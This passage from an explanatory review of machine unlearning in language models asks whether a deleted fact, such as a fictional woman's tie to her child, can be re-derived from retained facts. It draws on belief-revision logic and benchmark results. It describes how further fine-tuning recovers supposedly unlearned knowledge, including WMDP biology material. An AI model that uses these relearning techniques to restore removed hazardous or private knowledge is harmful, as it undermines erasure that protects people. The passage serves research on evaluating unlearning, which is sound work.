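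The minimum cut kept both models usable and scored higher than removing only the targets with all five unlearning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. But some of the gain came from training on more examples. When they enlarged the target-only forget set on Qwen to 236 examples, gradient ascent's effectiveness rose from 0.799 to 0.871. Adding supporting facts instead raised it to 0.926. Across the five methods, the extra examples account for between a third and three quarters of the improvement. At equal size, the cut also changed more of the nearby answers in every comparison. With gradient ascent, it left 74.5% of them unchanged, only slightly more than the 70.7% left unchanged by removing all the supporting facts.

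Removing only the target can even strengthen the evidence for it. In another test, the researchers trained Qwen with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters. Gradient ascent with a retain set had an effectiveness of −0.643, which means the model had, on balance, become more confident along the supporting paths. With the minimum cut, effectiveness was 0.548.

### What the search misses

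DUMIC can cut only the paths that it finds. On Gemma, its search found 1,376 verified paths, compared with 2,794 from searching the reference graph, so it missed at least half of the known paths. It found none for 7 of the 100 targets. On Qwen, it found 2,618 paths, compared with 3,197 from the reference graph, and none for 4 targets. Without the Jacobian lens, the search found only 828 paths on Gemma and 2,218 on Qwen.

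Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average over the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. One method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well. The search takes about 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 160 on Gemma, so a developer could run it more than once. But 200 facts is a small number for a developer who may receive requests from thousands of people.

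The effectiveness score measures confidence only along known paths, so it doesn't test whether someone can infer the target another way. The surname "Ross" is a clue to Wyatt's father, but no chain of facts in the graph represents it. Inference by elimination, which can reveal one deleted birthplace to someone who knows all the others, doesn't follow a path through the graph either. To find such routes, a person or another language model would have to try to infer the target from the facts left in the unlearned model.

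### Giving up a belief

Logicians studied the same choice decades before anyone tried to unlearn a fact from a language model, and one of their starting points was the law. When a legislature repeals a provision that other provisions still imply, it also has to change some of those, and the legal code may not determine which. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, showed how ranking the provisions can settle that choice.

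With Peter Gärdenfors, they developed this into a general theory of contraction, their term for giving up a belief. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of someone who believes two statements and a rule that derives a third from them. To stop believing the third, this person has to give up one of the first two or the rule, and there is "no purely logical reason" to prefer any of these options.

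Deep unlearning leaves the rule in place. Making the model forget that the child of a woman's husband is normally her child too would harm its reasoning about every family and wouldn't protect Camila, because users know the rule and can apply it themselves.

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) considers the largest sets of a person's beliefs that do not imply the unwanted one, called remainders. In the example with four facts, deleting one minimal set leaves the remainder {A, D}, and deleting the other leaves {B}. The paper's method, partial meet contraction, selects the best remainders and keeps only the beliefs that all of them share. If one remainder is clearly best, the person keeps all of it. But {A, D} and {B} have nothing in common, so a developer using this method who considered them equally good would delete all four facts.

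A later method, kernel contraction, comes closer to what the unlearning programs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines a kernel as a group of beliefs that implies the unwanted one and has no smaller part that does. The kernels for T are {T}, {A, B} and {B, D}. Contraction has to remove at least one belief from each. Removing T and B is enough, because B belongs to both of the other kernels.

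To choose between the options, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which he called epistemic entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. DUMIC's confidence weights also rank facts, but by the model's confidence in them rather than their usefulness. A rarely mentioned fact may therefore get a low weight even if it matters a great deal to the people it concerns.

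The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes beliefs that a person holds independently from those that merely follow from other beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore end up with different ones after giving up the same belief. The same may be true of models. Suppose one model learned T from a training example and another infers it from A and B. Both give the same answers, but deleting B removes T only from the second.

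Recovery, a disputed principle of contraction, requires that if someone gives up a belief and later adopts it again, they also regain everything they lost with it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and drops both beliefs. If a reliable source later says that Cleopatra had a child, that is no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Recovery would be a serious defect in erasure, because a user who mentioned that Wyatt is Camila's child could prompt the model to reveal her marriage as well.

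The comparison with belief is limited because people normally give up a belief when they have reason to doubt it, and the doubt extends to whatever implies it. If Wyatt turns out not to be Camila's child, then Xavier isn't her husband, or he isn't Wyatt's father, or the rule has an exception. Someone looking for the mistake can ask which supporting claim is least certain. But when Camila asks for erasure, all the facts are true, so the developer has to choose which to remove on other grounds, such as whom the loss would affect.

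### Whose facts are deleted

Both minimal sets in the example affect people other than Camila. Deleting {T, B} removes her marriage, which is also a fact about Xavier. Deleting {T, A, D} keeps the marriage but removes the tie between Wyatt and Xavier. Neither man asked for that, and neither A nor D mentions Camila. Both sets also remove the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother. If Wyatt were a public figure, people asking the model about his parents would get an incomplete answer or perhaps a wrong guess.

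One possible policy is to delete only the supporting facts that name the person who made the request. This always works for rules like those in EDU-RELAT, because everyone named in a rule's conclusion also appears in at least one of its premises. Any derivation of a fact about Camila therefore has to start from some fact that names her, and if the developer deletes all the family facts that name her, no chain of rules can lead back to T. EDU-RELAT has 100 people and 400 family facts, each naming two people, so the average person appears in eight facts. A method that could delete exactly those eight would do far less damage than gradient ascent, which erased about 160 facts from Llama 2.

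*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) goes further and aims to remove every triple that contains a given person as subject or object. The method prompts the model for facts about the person and then unlearns its answers. The developer doesn't have to search for supporting paths, but the method also removes facts about other people. In the paper's example, a model that has unlearned Harry Potter should no longer name him when asked who defeated Voldemort, so it also loses a fact about Voldemort. For Camila, this policy would remove her from what the model can say about her husband, children and siblings. She asked for one family tie to be removed and may not want to lose the others.

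DUMIC deletes the facts that the model is least sure of, which probably biases it towards deleting facts about private people. Models generally know more about people who appear often in their training data, so where a path runs through both a celebrity and a private person, DUMIC will often delete the private person's facts. A stranger's request could therefore remove a correct fact about that person from the model. A developer could adjust the selection rule to prevent this, for example by making DUMIC prefer to delete facts about the requester over facts about uninvolved people.

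Some facts may be too important to delete. If Xavier were a government minister, the public might have a legitimate interest in knowing both whom he married and who his children are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of belief change in which a person refuses to give up certain core beliefs. If the developer similarly protects both A and B, no deletion can prevent people from inferring T, and the developer can at most offer Camila a model that doesn't state T.

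## Testing whether a deleted fact can still be inferred

A developer who deletes Camila's tie to Wyatt, alone or along with its supporting facts, still has to check whether anyone can infer it. Most unlearning benchmarks don't help much with this, because they consist mainly of direct questions about the deleted facts.

### Direct questions

TOFU has 20 questions about each of its invented authors, and its forget sets include all the questions about each author they cover. The smallest covers two authors, with 40 questions. The retain set therefore has no other facts about a forgotten author. This means the test can't show whether a model can infer an author's birthplace from what it still knows about the author's parents.

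RWKU covers 200 famous people whom language models learned about in their original training. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) counts 13,131 questions about RWKU's forget set, including fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. Other RWKU questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. A right answer to one of these counts in the unlearning method's favour even if the neighbouring fact implies a deleted one.

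A model that only guesses on WMDP's multiple-choice questions may still supply the separate facts a person needs to work out an answer. MUSE, another common benchmark, scores models on six dimensions, but Wei and colleagues observe that it and the other three benchmarks generally treat facts as independent.

A more thorough test of Camila's request could use four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What a right answer reveals |
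|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores? | The model still states the fact |
| Reversed | Who is Wyatt Ross's mother? | The model still states the fact in reverse |
| Through the deleted fact | What is the job of Camila Flores's child? | The model may still be using the fact |
| Supporting facts | Who is Camila Flores's husband? Who is Wyatt Ross's father? | A person can infer the fact |

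Only the questions about supporting facts test for re-derivation, which means recovering the target from other facts with no trace of the target itself.

### The same fact in other words

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods with reworded and related questions. In their example, the deleted fact is that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. One question uses Charles's full name, Charles Philip Arthur George, another asks who William's father is, and a third asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The methods consistently failed to generalise to such questions, and the models could still recall paraphrased versions of the answers. The target facts were often still present in the models' middle layers.

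The researchers' own method, PerMU, adds random noise to the vectors for the name in a question, which disrupts the model's recall of facts about that person. PerMU compares the model's predictions with and without the noise, then trains the model to lower the probability of words that were likely only without the noise. The researchers report that PerMU improves unlearning by up to 50%. If a model still answers a reworded question correctly, the unlearning has failed, but a wrong answer shows only that the model didn't produce the fact, because none of these questions tests whether someone could infer it from other facts.

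Dahal and colleagues' benchmark, GONE, has the same limitation. It draws on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday associations such as what an object is used for. The researchers train the models to unlearn facts using only direct questions, then test them with reworded, reversed and multi-step ones. A method's score is 1 minus the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order, so a score of 1 means none of those words appear.

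These scores are for Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Wikidata questions. The last column measures the same overlap for retained facts, so higher is better there too.

| Method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Multi-step | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
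| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

The third method only adds a statement to the prompt that the model doesn't know the answer. It changes none of the model's parameters, yet it gets a perfect score on direct questions, so such a score is not evidence that the fact has been removed.

NEDS, the researchers' own method, applies NPO to the target fact and trains the model on ten neighbouring facts to protect them. The model refused to answer 71.5% of the time with the prompt instruction, but never after NEDS. Dahal and colleagues take this as evidence that NEDS removed the knowledge rather than hiding it, but a model that has learned to give wrong answers wouldn't refuse either. After NEDS, the model still gave the words of the correct answers to direct questions an average probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. In a separate test on 400 questions, NEDS scored only 0.062 for direct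 forgetting on the same model, which also casts doubt on the perfect score.

GONE can't detect re-derivation, because the researchers chose retained facts that can't be linked to the target in three steps or fewer. NEDS may make re-derivation easier. Camila's marriage to Xavier is a close neighbour of her relationship to Wyatt, so NEDS might train the model to remember one of the facts it could use to infer that relationship.

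### Questions that pass through the deleted fact

Multi-step questions are harder for a model to answer without the deleted fact. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) used multi-step questions from MQuAKE, a data set designed to test knowledge editing. Each question combines two to four facts. For example, answering "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" requires knowing that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he was born in Pretoria. The researchers made the model unlearn single facts and measured how often it still ranked the right answer first.

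On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, NPO with retain-set training lowered this accuracy from 99.2% to 66.8% for the deleted facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% for multi-step questions that used them. On the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 36.6% for the deleted facts but rose from 81.4% to 88.5% for the multi-step questions. Without retain-set training, every method made the models collapse.

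A right answer doesn't prove that the model still has the deleted fact. One question was which continent a French rugby club's country is in. Before any unlearning, Llama placed the club in the United Kingdom but still gave the correct answer, Europe. A right answer can still help a person work out the deleted fact, though. Someone who learns that Tesla's chief executive was born in Pretoria can look for business leaders born there.

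To block such questions, Choi and colleagues developed MUNCH. It uses GPT-4o to split a question into simpler ones and has the original model answer each of them. It then measures how unlikely those answers are under the unlearned model. If any answer is too unlikely, MUNCH refuses the whole question. For Llama unlearned with NPO, this cut accuracy on the multi-step forget questions from 90.0% to 7.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the retained ones from 95.4% to 86.2%.

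MUNCH suppresses the fact without removing it, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, and the developer has to keep the original model running. It would also do little for Camila. If someone asks who her husband is and then who Wyatt's father is, neither question depends on the deleted fact, so neither should trigger a refusal.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change to one fact spreads to facts that depend on it. It found that unlearning mostly fails to spread, whereas editing often spreads too far. However, the paper's "unlearning" trained the models to give a different answer, such as 1955 instead of 1953 for the discovery of DNA's double helix. The Llama 3 models then answered only about 16% to 23% of questions about the changed knowledge correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had barely learned the changes, so the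 failure of those changes to spread is weak evidence about real forgetting.

### Piecing the fact together from what remains

Wei and colleagues' test covers supporting facts. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, they chose 200 target facts that the model already knew. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph of over a million triples built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

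After unlearning, a program maps the model's remaining knowledge around each target. It starts with the target's subject, picks nearby entities from YAGO3-10 and asks the model whether particular relations hold between them, with yes, no or unknown as the possible answers. It keeps a triple if the answer is yes and has an entropy of at most 1 bit, which requires a probability of at least 50% for "yes". The program then repeats the process from each new entity and finally keeps only chains of up to three triples that lead from the target's subject to its object.

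A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the judge. It receives the triples with their entropies and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target, under instructions to use no outside knowledge. A rating of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target. The effectiveness score for one target is

(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before,

and the researchers average this over all 200 targets. A fall from 5 to 2 gives 0.6. A negative score means the target has become easier to infer. For comparison, they also calculate a direct score, for which the judge sees only the target triple and the model's confidence in it. DUMIC's effectiveness score is a different measure and involves no judge.

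The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO, training on random answers, and two methods that also train on retained facts, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. They applied each method to all of a model's parameters and, separately, through LoRA. They also presented the target facts either as sentences or as yes/no/unknown questions. That makes 40 combinations across the two models, and in every one of them the score was lower when the judge saw the supporting facts. These are five of the combinations:

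| Model and method | Format | Direct score | With supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO with LoRA | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama, SCRUB, all parameters | Questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, all parameters | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen, SCRUB, all parameters | Questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

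Wei and colleagues stress that the score fell by more than 30% in over half of the combinations. But percentages exaggerate the difference where a method had hardly worked. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. Among the 12 combinations with a direct score of at least 0.5, the falls ranged from 2% to 31%. A developer who relied on direct questions would therefore overestimate even the more successful methods, but usually by a moderate amount.

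The highest scores came from models that had also lost much of their other knowledge. Among the combinations that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, none scored above 0.585 with supporting facts included. Some high scores are also hard to interpret because unlearning in this question format discourages the answer "yes", and some models no longer reliably gave any of the three permitted answers. The program drops a supporting fact whenever the model doesn't answer "yes", even if the model would still state it in ordinary conversation.

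### How far to trust the judge

One deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this triple from 0.252 to 1.127, so it looked forgotten. But the model still retained two related triples, that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted triple from these two. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a firm can work for a property company without designing every building the company owns.

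In other cases, the model had kept the same fact in different wording. After it had "forgotten" that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers F.C., it still agreed that Morten worked there. The judge counted this as support for the deleted fact, although it is closer to a paraphrase than to an inference. The difference between the direct score and the score with supporting facts therefore reflects both incomplete removal and inference from related facts.

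Facts the model is less sure of also matter, because an adversary can combine several uncertain clues to make a good guess. Unlearning appeared more effective when the researchers lowered the entropy limit, so that only facts the model was surer of counted. At a limit of 0.5 bits, the model has to give "yes" a probability of about 89% or more.

To check the judge, three PhD students rated the evidence for 50 targets, with some triples hidden at random to vary its strength. Their average ratings correlated strongly with o4-mini's. Some disagreements were the students' mistakes. One human rating was 0 for the claim that Gmina Cybinka, a Polish district, is in Słubice County, even though that exact triple was one of the 47 listed. In other cases, the judge missed chains that the students found.

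One such chain was supposed to show that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The model's steps were that Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. The human rating was 4 and the judge's was 1. The conclusion is true, but the middle step is backwards, because Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County. An adversary who trusted such chains would also reach many false conclusions. The test doesn't count these, because the judge starts with the correct target and only decides whether the evidence supports it.

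A high rating therefore means that someone who already suspects the fact could find support for it in the model. An adversary who didn't already suspect who Camila's child was would also have to rule out the other candidates. A low rating means that the judge found no convincing way to infer the fact from the triples it received. The program may have missed other supporting facts, especially any that are not in YAGO3-10. Wei and colleagues also accept that a real adversary might reason better than their judge.

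### When retained and deleted knowledge overlap

A supporting fact belongs to the retain set but also reveals something about the forget set. Most benchmarks avoid this overlap by choosing retain questions on distant subjects. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to study the overlap. One of their examples is the question of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon, so it is unclear how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

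Most of BLUR's questions are simpler combinations. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of a kingdom in another fantasy series. The model should have forgotten only the first answer. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the retained question remained after unlearning. After NPO on the Harry Potter material, the overlap was 0.302 when they asked the retained question alone and 0.151 when they asked both together. On RWKU, it fell from 0.191 to 0.053. Hu and colleagues give no such comparison for the original model, which might also answer less fully when asked two questions at once.

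Another test replaced a wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with a term from the forget set. For instance, an algebra question gained the option "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. This lowered the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 61.0% to 49.7% but had little effect on models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB.

A low score on either test means the model has lost access to knowledge it should have kept, at least when forgotten material appears in the same prompt. A low score is not evidence that a deleted fact cannot be inferred, because an adversary can ask about the supporting facts in separate prompts.

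### How the training text affects the result

The same unlearning method can succeed or fail depending on how the original training text presented the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on different versions of the facts about TOFU's authors and the invented family that includes Camila, then applied gradient ascent and the task-vector method at increasing strength. Their score compares how quickly a model loses the target facts and the facts it should keep, and a score of 0.5 means it loses both at about the same rate.

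Facts were harder to remove if the training text had stated them in three wordings instead of one. If only the retained facts had several wordings, the target facts were easier to remove without damaging the rest. Giving every fact several wordings also improved the overall result. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to organise its knowledge so that individual facts are easier to target.

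Combining several facts in one paragraph had the largest effect. When the models had learned from short biographies and had to forget one fact from each, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every case, compared with generally around 0.6 or higher when each training example contained a single fact. Removing all the facts in a biography together worked better, and so did giving each fact its own sentence. Ordinary text rarely separates facts this way, so benchmarks built from single facts probably make unlearning look easier than it would be for a model trained on real biographies.

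These scores measure whether a model can still complete a statement of the deleted fact, and a method scores better if it keeps all the other facts. If a developer removes Camila's tie to Wyatt from a model that learned each fact separately, the model is more likely to still know whom she married and who Wyatt's father is. The removal then scores better, but the tie is just as easy to infer. If the model learned about the family from a single paragraph, the same method might also damage those supporting facts. That would protect Camila better, but only by accident, and the model would lose other facts about her family.

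## Telling a hidden fact from a re-derived one

Questioning a model shows only what it can answer now. Facts that unlearning seemed to remove can return when a company trains the model further for its own work, even if the new training data doesn't contain those facts. Researchers call this relearning.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child. A hospital then trains the model on its own letters, and the model names Wyatt as her child again. The original training may have left a hidden trace, which is information in the model's parameters that unlearning suppressed but didn't remove. Or the model may have re-derived the fact from Camila's marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father. A hidden trace is a fault in the unlearning method that a better method could fix. Re-derivation can happen even after perfect unlearning, so to prevent it the developer would have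 to delete supporting facts too.

### Two controls

One control uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as random birth years assigned to invented people. If, after unlearning, a model is retrained only on some people's birth years and then recovers other people's more often than chance would predict, it must have kept a trace of the ones it recovered.

The other control also works for facts that follow from others, but it requires a retrained model, which never trained on the forget set. Researchers give the unlearned model and the retrained model the same further training, then ask both about the forgotten facts. Suppose both models start at 5% accuracy, and the unlearned model rises to 70% and the retrained model to 40%. The evidence for hidden traces is the difference:

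accuracy of unlearned model − accuracy of retrained model = 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points.

The retrained model has no leftover traces of the forgotten facts, so its 40% must come from inference, guessing or answers in the new training data. Hidden traces could account for more than 30 points, because the unlearned model may also have traces of facts it could have inferred.

This comparison matters most when the further training could help the model infer the answer. Training on other families' relationships might restore access to what the model once learned about Camila, but it might also teach the model how husbands, fathers and children are related. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a similar effect, in which models use facts from earlier training to interpret new training examples.

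Retraining a large language model is too expensive for most studies. It costs much less to retrain when the facts are invented, because researchers add them to an existing model by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that they can repeat without the forget set. Fazel and colleagues make the same comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which cost even less to retrain.

### Training on some facts to recover others

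Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts that are hard to guess from one another. They then retrained it on most of those facts (the accessible facts, T) and tested it on the rest (the held-out facts, V). If unlearning had only made the model less likely to give a certain kind of answer, training on T might undo this for V as well.

They used four data sets:

| Data set | Content | How the model learned it |
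|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions from subject groups with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and computer security, without near-duplicates | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented names | Fine-tuning |

Each test had 628 accessible facts and 157 held-out ones. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning the facts, but multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the tests.

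The main measure is the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V,

with both models tested after training on T. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. For the three data sets from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain this. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years data so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

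The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost all the facts would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scores 80%. A rate of 88% is far above that, but it doesn't mean exactly 88% of the facts were still in the model.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

For the random birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. Since the original model can't score more than 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods must have scored below 35%. Deeb and Roger also trained a model that had never seen the birthdays on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%. This is a small-scale version of the retrained-model control, and it suggests that the two methods had left little that this training could recover.

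Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can reverse more easily. If so, tests that first teach the model invented facts, such as TOFU and the invented-family test, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in the original training.

An earlier version of the experiment led to the opposite conclusion. It accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and training on T recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and the result changed, so a small flaw in the data can apparently decide the outcome of such a test.

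To check that their method could find a fact they knew was there, they built a model with facts deliberately hidden in it. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned them stayed the same. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%.

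A fact may still be in the model even if training on T fails to recover it. The unlearning method might suppress each fact in a different part of the model, so restoring access to some facts would not restore access to the others.

### Why the 88% is no guide to Camila's case

Deeb and Roger's result is strong evidence of hidden traces because they chose facts that leave little room for inference. Knowing when *Pac-Man* was released doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. The model may still be able to infer some facts from what it retains. For example, Juan Carlos succeeded Franco within days of Franco's death in 1975. But it is hard to see how inference could restore nearly all the lost accuracy in three very different data sets.

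The same choice excludes facts like Camila's tie to Wyatt, so the experiment doesn't test re-derivation. Even if a new method cut the recovery rate to chance, someone could still try to work out that tie by asking the model who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is.

### Recovery from related text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models further on text related to the forgotten material that did not contain the answers. They recovered several kinds of information, though the models may have inferred some of it.

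Book titles gave some of the clearest evidence that unlearning had hidden a fact rather than removed it. The researchers used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors, then trained it on questions about those authors that left out one book by each. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Training on questions that mentioned only the first title made the model produce the second, which could not be deduced from those questions. This worked for over 70% of the titles after light unlearning, but longer unlearning made it harder.

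A model that had memorised part of a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it came closer to the original wording again after training on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. Those facts don't determine the novel's wording, so the model must have kept a trace of the text.

Llama 2 also began producing the name "Hermione Granger" again after training on Harry Potter text that did not contain it. The model could not have learned the name from this text, but its earlier training data probably included many websites about her. A model retrained without the experiment's forget set might therefore produce her name too.

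The results on WMDP are the hardest to interpret. The researchers trained unlearned models on general articles about the subjects of some test questions, and a language model then scored the answers from 1 to 10. NPO had lowered Zephyr-7B's average score from 5.92 to 1, and the further training raised it to 5.08. Part of this recovery could be inference, since general biology implies some specialised answers. The unlearned models had also written garbled text, so writing clearly again would alone have raised their scores.

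Hu and colleagues removed the chance of inference in an experiment with lists of common first names. Some lists repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". After the model had unlearned these lists, it never produced the pair. The researchers then trained it on the beginnings of the lists, each ending with "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. These are the shares of tests in which the model went on to write "Mark":

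| Steps of further training | Pair once per original list | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

No rule makes "Mark" follow "Anthony", and every column used the same kind of further training. Recovery depended on how strongly the model had originally learned the pair. Training on gibberish also brought the pair back in 9% of tests, although gibberish contains no evidence about names.

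### Recovery from unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, made two models unlearn biology as a whole and then trained them on ordinary web text. Their unlearning methods were RMU and LLMU. LLMU combined gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Model and method | Original biology accuracy | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
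| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

These scores are from 1,000 training steps, but 100 were enough for a full recovery in most cases. So little general text probably could not teach a model biology, or give it the premises to infer the subject. The scores after unlearning were also well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often gave no valid answer. When Zephyr with LLMU did give a valid answer, it was right 47% of the time.

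Measurements inside models fit this explanation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed a model's internal vectors in the first two thirds of its layers. Most of the change came near the output, where the model turns these vectors into words. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much of the forgotten knowledge remained in the internal vectors of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded more often on models that retained more of this knowledge.

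### The form of the sentence

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same topic loses most of its advantage over unrelated text in bringing facts back when models receive equal training on each. Researchers had assumed that related text worked best, and tests in the BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this. But the sets of related and unrelated text in those tests differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. With equal training, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text did about as well as related text on the Harry Potter questions.

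They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately. They took a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned ten TOFU authors and tried to recover those authors' full names by training it further. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. With all three unlearning methods, the questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, they recovered names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors recovered none.

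This is good evidence against re-derivation, although the researchers did not design the test for that purpose. The questions about the same authors contained their names and facts such as their birthplaces, so a reader could have worked out the answers from them. The similarly worded questions contained no information about the forgotten authors, yet they recovered the names better.

Answers in TOFU repeat phrases such as "The full name of the author is". According to Yoon and colleagues, the result arose because unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. Further training on similar sentences restored the phrases, which led the model to produce the names again.

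They therefore reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, the same further training recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge because it needed fewer steps to forget. So if the developer had unlearned Camila's tie to Wyatt in only one wording, questions about strangers' children could restore the model's knowledge of it.

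### When forgetting seems permanent

Even if a forgotten fact doesn't return, the model may have lost much else. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts outcomes by whether further training restores the forgotten material and whether the knowledge the model was meant to keep also collapsed. Of the four combinations, developers want permanent forgetting without a collapse.

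The researchers made Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of requests. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. "Selective" is a method that changes only the parameters with the most influence on the forget set and also trains on retained data.

| Method and further training | Forget-set accuracy: original, unlearned, retrained further | Retain-set accuracy: original, unlearned, retrained further |
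|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, low learning rate; then the forget set | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, higher learning rate; then the forget set | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |
| Selective, 50 requests; then half the retain set | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Selective, 50 requests; then unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |

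In the first row, the further training used the forget set itself, so it could have taught the model the forgotten material again. The retain-set score is better evidence of suppression because it returned almost to its original level even though the retain set wasn't part of that training.

The selective method came closest to what developers want, and Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible". But it lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, and the further training used none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

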